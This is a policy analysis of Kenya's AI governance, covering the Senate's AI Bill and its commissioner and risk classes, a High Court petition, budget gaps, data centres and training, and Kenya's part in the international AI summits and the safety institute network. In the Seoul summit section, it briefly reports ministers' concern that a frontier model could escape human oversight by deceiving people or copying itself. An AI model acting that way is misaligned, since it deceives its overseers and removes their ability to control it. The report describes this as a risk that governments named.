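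There is little to judge so far. Neither Etyang nor CIPIT names a chair or any members for the committee, or reports that it has met. The Cabinet created it three weeks before the ministry published a policy with its own steering committee. Unless their roles are clearly divided, the two committees could end up steering the same strategy.

### The AI Bill

Kabogo had promised to send an AI bill to parliament by late July 2025. Senator Karen Nyamu instead sponsored the bill that arrived, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (the AI Bill). The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and read it for the first time on 2 April. A first reading only introduces a bill, and senators debate its contents at the second. The AI Bill was still before the Senate in August, according to Kambua, and any later progress is unconfirmed.

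#### The commissioner

Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a law centred on an AI commissioner, who would run an independent office. Within seven days of a vacancy, the Public Service Commission, which recruits for the state, would have to invite applications. It would then interview candidates and send the president three names, ranked by merit. The president would pick one and ask parliament to approve the choice. Candidates would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. The commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once.

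The commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The office would also run regulatory sandboxes, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems.

The office would have strong powers but less independence than the Bill declares. The president could remove the commissioner on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, for reasons including incompetence and misconduct. The Public Service Commission would investigate complaints first and the commissioner could offer a defence, which gives some protection. Even so, the commissioner would supervise AI in government while a member of that government had a say in whether the commissioner kept the job. The commissioner would also chair the office's advisory committee, which reserves seats for public bodies, county nominees, ethics experts and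 civil society, but none for companies.

#### Risk classes and penalties

The commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes:

- **unacceptable risk**, for systems that pose severe threats, which nobody could run except where regulations allow it;
- **high risk**, for systems in critical sectors such as health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration;
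- **limited risk**, for moderate risks;
- **minimal risk**, for negligible ones.

Anyone who supplies or uses a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights before deployment, keep records, and make its decisions explainable.

The Bill's high-risk class is very wide and includes five of the Strategy's eight priority areas for AI (health, education, agriculture, public services and security). Read literally, the Bill could put an app that recommends fertiliser in the same class as software that decides who gets a loan. The Cabinet Secretary would write the detailed criteria and could narrow the class through regulations, but until then the heaviest duties would fall on uses that the Strategy wants to encourage.

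The most serious offences carry a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. They include running a banned system, deploying a high-risk one without an assessment, and failing to assess the effect of AI on jobs. Hiding required information, obstructing the commissioner or causing harm by breaking the ethical guidelines carries a fine of up to one million shillings or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take due care to prevent it would also be guilty.

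A fine of five million shillings could ruin a Kenyan start-up but would hardly affect a large foreign company, though the threat of prison might worry its directors. The offence of breaking ethical guidelines is also troubling, because the commissioner would write the guidelines and could therefore change what counts as a crime without a vote in parliament.

Another offence covers fake images, video or audio of a person made without consent, if they cause or are likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a loss of privacy. That would help victims of fake sexual images. It could also cover satire of politicians, who are unlikely to consent to it.

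#### Too early?

The Strategy called for a law only after a national policy and a period of voluntary rules. Nyamu introduced the Bill before the ministry had published even a draft of the policy, so the Bill skips most of that gradual process. The accounting firm EY (2026), however, describes it as a significant step in the process.

Supporters of an early law have a good argument. The memorandum attached to the Bill cites gaps in existing law and the need for a dedicated oversight body. Companies and public bodies already use AI, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 covers only some of the possible harms. The August 2027 general election makes the matter more urgent, because fake recordings of candidates could do damage well before a slower process produced a rule against them.

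The objection is that parliament would fix rules before the government had decided what it wanted from them. Issaias and two Bowmans colleagues raised the question in April in an article subtitled "Proposed too soon?". CIPIT, more mildly, asks that the eventual law draw on the policy and on evidence from carrying it out. It also notes that the draft National Data Governance Policy, which the ministry published in May 2026, warns against stand-alone laws that don't fit into a common framework. *A Deep-Dive of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026* (Gichana, 2026) explains that the draft extends Kenya's data policy beyond privacy to the use and economic value of data, especially data that is not about individuals. The data governance policy is the closest thing to progress on the Strategy's data pillar, though it too is a draft.

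In section 3.5.1 of the draft AI Policy, the ministry commits the government to a separate AI act that would create the council. Kambua points out that the draft does not acknowledge the Bill already before the Senate. The two plans overlap in several places.

| | AI Bill | Draft AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Senator Karen Nyamu | ICT ministry |
| Main authority | AI commissioner | Council, with a secretariat in the ministry |
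| Public register | High-risk systems | AI systems in the public sector |
| Testing of models | Commissioner's audits | Kenya AI Safety Institute |
| Legal force | Binding if parliament passes it | None without a new act |

Passing both the ministry's bill and Nyamu's Bill unchanged would give Kenya two authorities with similar duties, and companies would not know which one to obey. The objection about timing is weaker, because the ministry missed its own deadline for a bill and has little reason to object that someone else introduced one. The ministry would do better to seek amendments to Nyamu's Bill than to start again. It doesn't have long, since unfinished bills lapse when parliament's term ends at the 2027 election.

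### The court petition

Three petitioners, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, asked the High Court to make the government publish a comprehensive draft AI policy framework and to stop it from using "high-risk" AI systems in the meantime. According to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*, they argued that the ministry's delay violates the constitution because people harmed by AI in areas such as hiring, lending and policing have no effective remedy. They also warned of fake videos and automated disinformation in the 2027 election.

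The judge, Edward Muriithi, agreed that the case was urgent but refused to halt the government's AI systems. He considered the request too broad to grant before hearing the other side, and set a hearing for 19 February 2026. His procedural ruling did not decide whether the government had broken the constitution.

Nairobi Leo (2026) dates the order to Thursday 5 February, though it is sometimes dated 6 February. In early March 2026, Kenya Law's public list of the court's decisions, *High Court at Kerugoya*, showed two rulings for February, neither of them in this case. A short order on urgency may never appear there as a full ruling, so its absence is not suspicious, but the date and the judge's words come from press reports.

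The outcome of the February hearing is unconfirmed. In August, Muthoni's *From AI to Bomas tally* listed AI-driven manipulation among the election disputes still before the courts, and this petition may be one of them. The ministry has since published a draft policy, which meets part of the petitioners' demand. The case probably did not prompt the draft, because work on it had begun the previous November.

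### Money

Officials announced Sh152 billion for the Strategy at its launch, which is Sh30.4 billion (about $240 million) a year if spread evenly over five years. At that rate, Kenya would have spent roughly Sh50 billion by December 2026. The Strategy also relies on private money, but the state has to pay for part of the plan, and the ministry was already short of funds for other work.

In May 2026 Kabogo and Tanui appeared before the National Assembly's committee on communication and innovation to discuss the 2026/27 budget. The committee heard that major digital programmes could slow down without another Sh9.3 billion, according to Radio Generation's *Parliament told Sh9.3 billion gap could stall digital superhighway projects*. The "digital superhighway" is the government's programme of internet networks and online services. The Strategy would cost, in an average year, more than three times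 the Sh9.3 billion shortfall. Kenya News Agency, the state news service, reported that Kabogo presented the ministry's priorities and achievements, and that lawmakers and officials discussed proposed funding cuts.

The committee's chairman, John Kiarie, had doubts about starting anything new. "Where will you get funds for the new projects?" he asked at a hearing on the government's broader spending plans, according to the Parliament of Kenya. Tanui promised a report. Stephen Isaboke, the Principal Secretary for broadcasting and telecommunications, suggested raising money against future user fees, as the roads sector does. That would bring in cash sooner but commit income that the department will need later.

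The clearest evidence is Kihaki's November 2026 article, *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*, which reported that the government had no dedicated budget allocation for AI. The government could still have spent money on AI, because the National Treasury's *Programme Based Budget of the National Government of Kenya* (2026) divides spending by department and programme, so AI work can be funded from a broader programme. In May, according to a Techweez headline, the government was also seeking Sh2.7 billion for AI tools to monitor social media, which has little to do with the Strategy's plans for farmers, patients and pupils.

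The Strategy has no separate budget line, so Parliament can't easily tell how much money has gone to it, and officials can move the money elsewhere without anyone noticing. The original Sh152 billion also looks like an aspiration, because nobody can compare it with a figure for actual spending.

### Results on the ground

The largest project relevant to the three promised data centres predates the Strategy. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion investment package for Kenya. The main element was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would run on geothermal power and host Microsoft's cloud services for East Africa. The companies aimed to launch these services within two years of signing final agreements. It is unconfirmed whether the centre was under construction by December 2026.

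Even a finished centre at Olkaria would be weak evidence that the Strategy was working, because the companies announced it ten months before the Strategy was launched. The centre would also be a commercial service, so Kenyan researchers and start-ups would have to pay to use it unless the government bought capacity for them. The computing programme in the draft AI Policy would have to do roughly that.

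More has happened in training. In October 2026, Njaaga reported in *Why AI skills are becoming a new battleground for Kenya's tech industry* that AI courses were expanding and that students at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology were joining programmes in AI and advanced coding. Kenya needs this kind of retraining in the short term, but employer demand may explain it as well as the Strategy does. It also doesn't count towards the flagship talent project, an AI curriculum for schools.

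Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* that the government signed a joint declaration in September 2026 with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The declaration covers skills, research, safety and the use of AI in public services. It could give civil servants useful training sooner than a new Kenyan institution could, but it may also make public services more dependent on a foreign model. Two months before the signing, the ministry had published a draft policy meant to reduce that dependence.

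## What part has Kenya played in the international AI summits?

Kenya joined agreements at each of the first three international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France. Between summits, it also joined a network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own. The summit agreements are political statements without legal force, so Kenya could decide how far to act on them.

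| Summit | Who represented Kenya | What Kenya joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Unconfirmed | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Unconfirmed | The ministers' statement, but not the leaders' declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | William Kabogo and Philip Thigo | The summit statement and three smaller initiatives |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

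### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI models. The list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), includes Kenya but names no delegates. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries that agreed to the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

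The countries agreed that "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt risk-based policies and support an international research network. They also welcomed help for developing countries that want to build their own AI capacity. The declaration set no deadlines for national policies and let each country adapt its approach to its circumstances, so Kenya could have met its promises with almost any policy that dealt with risk.

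In the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), a press release from the first day of the Bletchley summit, Eliud Owalo, then Kenya's ICT minister, said a new funding partnership would "ensure that developing countries are not left behind in the AI revolution". It is unclear from the release whether he attended the summit. The partners, including Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, planned to put £80 million into AI projects, starting in Africa, with £38 million coming from Britain. The programme would support "innovation and scaling in Kenya", but the British government gave no figure for the country.

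### Seoul, May 2024

At the Seoul summit, Kenya joined the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration on 21 May, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Digital Policy Alert does not list Kenya among the signatories. The declaration's annex dealt with cooperation on safety science. On 22 May, Kenya joined 26 other countries and the EU in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

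It is unclear whether any Kenyan official attended the Seoul summit in person. Kenya is missing from the list of participants published by the UK government, a co-host, in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and from the list of main participants published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024). The British list omits eight of the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement, including Nigeria and the Netherlands. These countries most likely endorsed it without attending in person, though the lists could be incomplete.

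The statement is the most specific text on AI safety that Kenya has joined. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could help a group make chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They accepted a role in managing the risks of models available in their countries, which would include foreign ones. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as the main result, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit.

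The ministers also saw a need for safety tests that account for differences in language and culture. The Strategy, which came out ten months later, left out the severe risks they had described.

### The network of safety institutes

On 21 November 2024, representatives of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that work on testing AI models. Philip Thigo, Special Envoy on Technology, represented Kenya, the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

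Kenya could join the network without an institute because it also admitted "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety, according to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024). The network grew out of the safety science annex from Seoul, and Kenya was the only member that had not signed the annex. Kenya still had no institute in July 2026, when the draft AI Policy proposed one.

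Members of the network cooperate on research, best practices and model evaluation, according to the state broadcaster KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Membership seems to carry no binding duties. Thigo represented Kenya at the launch, so his office probably fills the country's seat, but his post is diplomatic and it is unclear who in government would test a model.

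The members reportedly later renamed the network, dropping the word "safety" and referring instead to measurement and evaluation. Kenya also reportedly took part in a joint test of models in several languages, including Kiswahili. If so, it contributed Kiswahili expertise that most other members could not easily have supplied.

### Paris, February 2025

Kenya was more active in Paris. Kabogo and Thigo led the delegation, less than four weeks after the National Assembly approved Kabogo as minister. Kenya had also sat in the working groups and steering committees that prepared the summit, along with Mauritania, Senegal, South Africa and Togo, according to TechTrendsKE's *CS Kabogo, Amb. Thigo Lead Kenyan Delegation as France AI Summit Begins*.

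Kenya joined four things there:

- the main text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission;
- a charter on AI in the public interest, which ten countries adopted and which favours openness, accountability and good public data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*;
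- Current AI (2025), a partnership of governments, foundations and technology companies, with Kenya as one of nine country partners;
- a coalition on AI's environmental impact, whose members include the UN Environment Programme, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*.

Britain and the United States are not among the listed signatories of the AI Action Summit's statement. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They set no risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by then.

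This agenda suited Kenya better than Bletchley's because it included help for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. An opinion article in the government's voice (Mwananchi, 2025) said Kenya was proud to have "played a significant role in shaping the outcomes". Kenya had seats in the working groups, so it plausibly had some influence. But the statement doesn't record who proposed what, and the French hosts may have wanted the same things.

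### New Delhi, February 2026

The best record of Kenya's part in the India summit comes from an event in Nairobi on 30 January. Thigo's office hosted it with Microsoft, the UN Development Programme and several others. Wadhwani AI, one of the co-hosts, came up with the idea for the event, according to the High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC's Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026).

*TechPlomacy* (2026), a newsletter from the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, describes what participants wanted from the New Delhi summit. They thought discussion of AI in poorer countries should be less "risk-centric" and focus more on getting useful systems into public services. They complained that trial projects rarely grow into national ones, and that energy shortages hold back the training of local models. These are reasonable priorities for Kenya, though they are slightly at odds with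 its membership in a safety-testing network.

Who spoke for Kenya in New Delhi, what they said and whether Kenya endorsed any text there are all unconfirmed.

### The minister and the envoy

The division of summit work between the ICT ministry and Thigo seems to rest more on habit than on any clear rule. The minister speaks for the government at large events, while Thigo maintains relationships between events. Sometimes both appear, as they did in Paris and at an Italian-backed forum in Nairobi in February 2026, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026). Neither led at an African AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, where Prime Cabinet Secretary Musalia Mudavadi represented Kenya, according to NACOSTI's *Kenya to Take Lead in Ethical, Inclusive and Innovation Driven AI Adoption* (2025).

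Thigo's office also does a good deal of work at home. In January 2026 alone, according to its newsletter, it did the following:

- helped prepare public consultations on the draft AI Policy with the ICT ministry;
- picked 17 projects from a list of 40 as "missions" to carry out the Strategy;
- ran a session for senior Cabinet staff on using AI in government decisions;
- discussed a prize for work on AI safety with a possible partner;
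- held talks with the African company Cassava Technologies about installing 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips in Kenya.

The chips could help Kenyan developers more than any summit statement if Cassava installs them and start-ups can afford to use them. Their arrival is unconfirmed.

It is useful for the same person to negotiate abroad and help write policy at home, but this makes it hard to tell who is responsible for the Strategy. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* credits Thigo with leading the Strategy's creation, although the ICT ministry controlled the steering committee.

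#### Thigo's three concerns

Thigo described his main worries about AI in an August 2026 interview that allAfrica republished. The first was the loss of human agency, and he said people are "outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines". The second was child safety. He said parents were letting technology raise their children, and he wanted families to understand it better rather than have the government ban it.

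The third was exclusion. Thigo fears that AI will shut most people out of opportunity because it changes faster than they can adapt. He also argued that expensive computing could make AI unaffordable in areas such as small-scale farming, and that sectors should share computing to lower its price.

These are real problems for Kenya, and they mostly involve AI that works as its makers intended. The point about shared computing is more practical than much of what the summits produced. The three do not include weapons or loss of control, which the ministers named in Seoul. That omission may be weak evidence of his wider views, since a radio interview is not a full statement of policy.

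Kenya's AI diplomacy has advanced furthest on child safety. Presidents Ruto and Macron discussed it at a France-Africa summit in Nairobi, and in September 2026 Thigo said Kenya was working with other countries on an AI safety declaration. Australia and Britain are involved, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the countries have agreed on a text.

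### What changed at home?

The summits' clearest effect in Kenya was probably foreign support. Britain and Canada, two of the partners in the fund announced at Bletchley, later supported the Strategy, and Britain also supported the draft AI Policy. Britain and Kenya set up a joint AI Challenge after a Kenyan delegation spent two days visiting Britain's AI sector, according to ACTS's *How Kenya and the UK are Shaping Responsible AI Innovation*. But the two governments already had close ties and might have done much of this without a summit.

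The summits' effect on Kenyan policy is harder to establish. The most likely example is the planned safety institute, which appeared in the Strategy four months after Kenya joined the network. Membership gave Kenya an obvious reason to want an institute, but neither the ministry nor Thigo has publicly confirmed the connection.

Another possible route is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The ministers in Seoul welcomed work on the first edition and promised to support later ones. In September 2026, Kimaiyo reported that researchers and policymakers had discussed the 2026 edition at Daystar University in Kenya. An official from the ICT Security Directorate represented the government, according to The Standard, and the British High Commissioner spoke about Britain's partnership with Kenya on AI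 safety.

The meeting presented the evidence on advanced AI to people who could use it. But it took place about a month after the ministry stopped taking comments on the draft AI Policy, so nobody could draw on the discussion in a submission. The ministry could still use the report when it revises the draft.

Kenya has also dealt directly with an AI developer. It signed its September 2026 declaration with Anthropic days after the company named Kenya in a threat report, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. Such an agreement could give Kenyan officials better access to information about a frontier model than the summits have, though it depends on the company's goodwill.

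### Does Kenya shape global rules?

The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* argues that Kenya now influences how the world governs AI, while most developing countries only respond to rules that larger economies write. Kenya co-hosted a summit on military AI in September 2024 with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain, according to *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Thigo joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023. He could give his views there, but the body could only advise and his seat did not give Kenya a vote.

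The newspaper says that Kenya and Sweden jointly led the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, but Sweden's partner was probably Zambia.

The Standard also credits Kenya with helping to establish the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026 (allAfrica, 2026). Kenya had supported the idea in the Paris statement, but so had every other signatory.

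At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, Kenya led the effort to pass a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI. The Standard calls it the first global resolution to link the governance of AI with the environment. Through it, governments told the UN Environment Programme to assess the environmental impacts of AI systems and report back.

To get it, Kenya had to accept the removal of references to water and energy use, which Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced after objecting to provisions on the impacts of AI over its whole life cycle. Water and energy use are two of the main environmental impacts of running data centres. The UN agency can presumably still study both, since its task covers environmental impacts in general, but governments that would rather it didn't can now cite the removal as a reason to leave them out.
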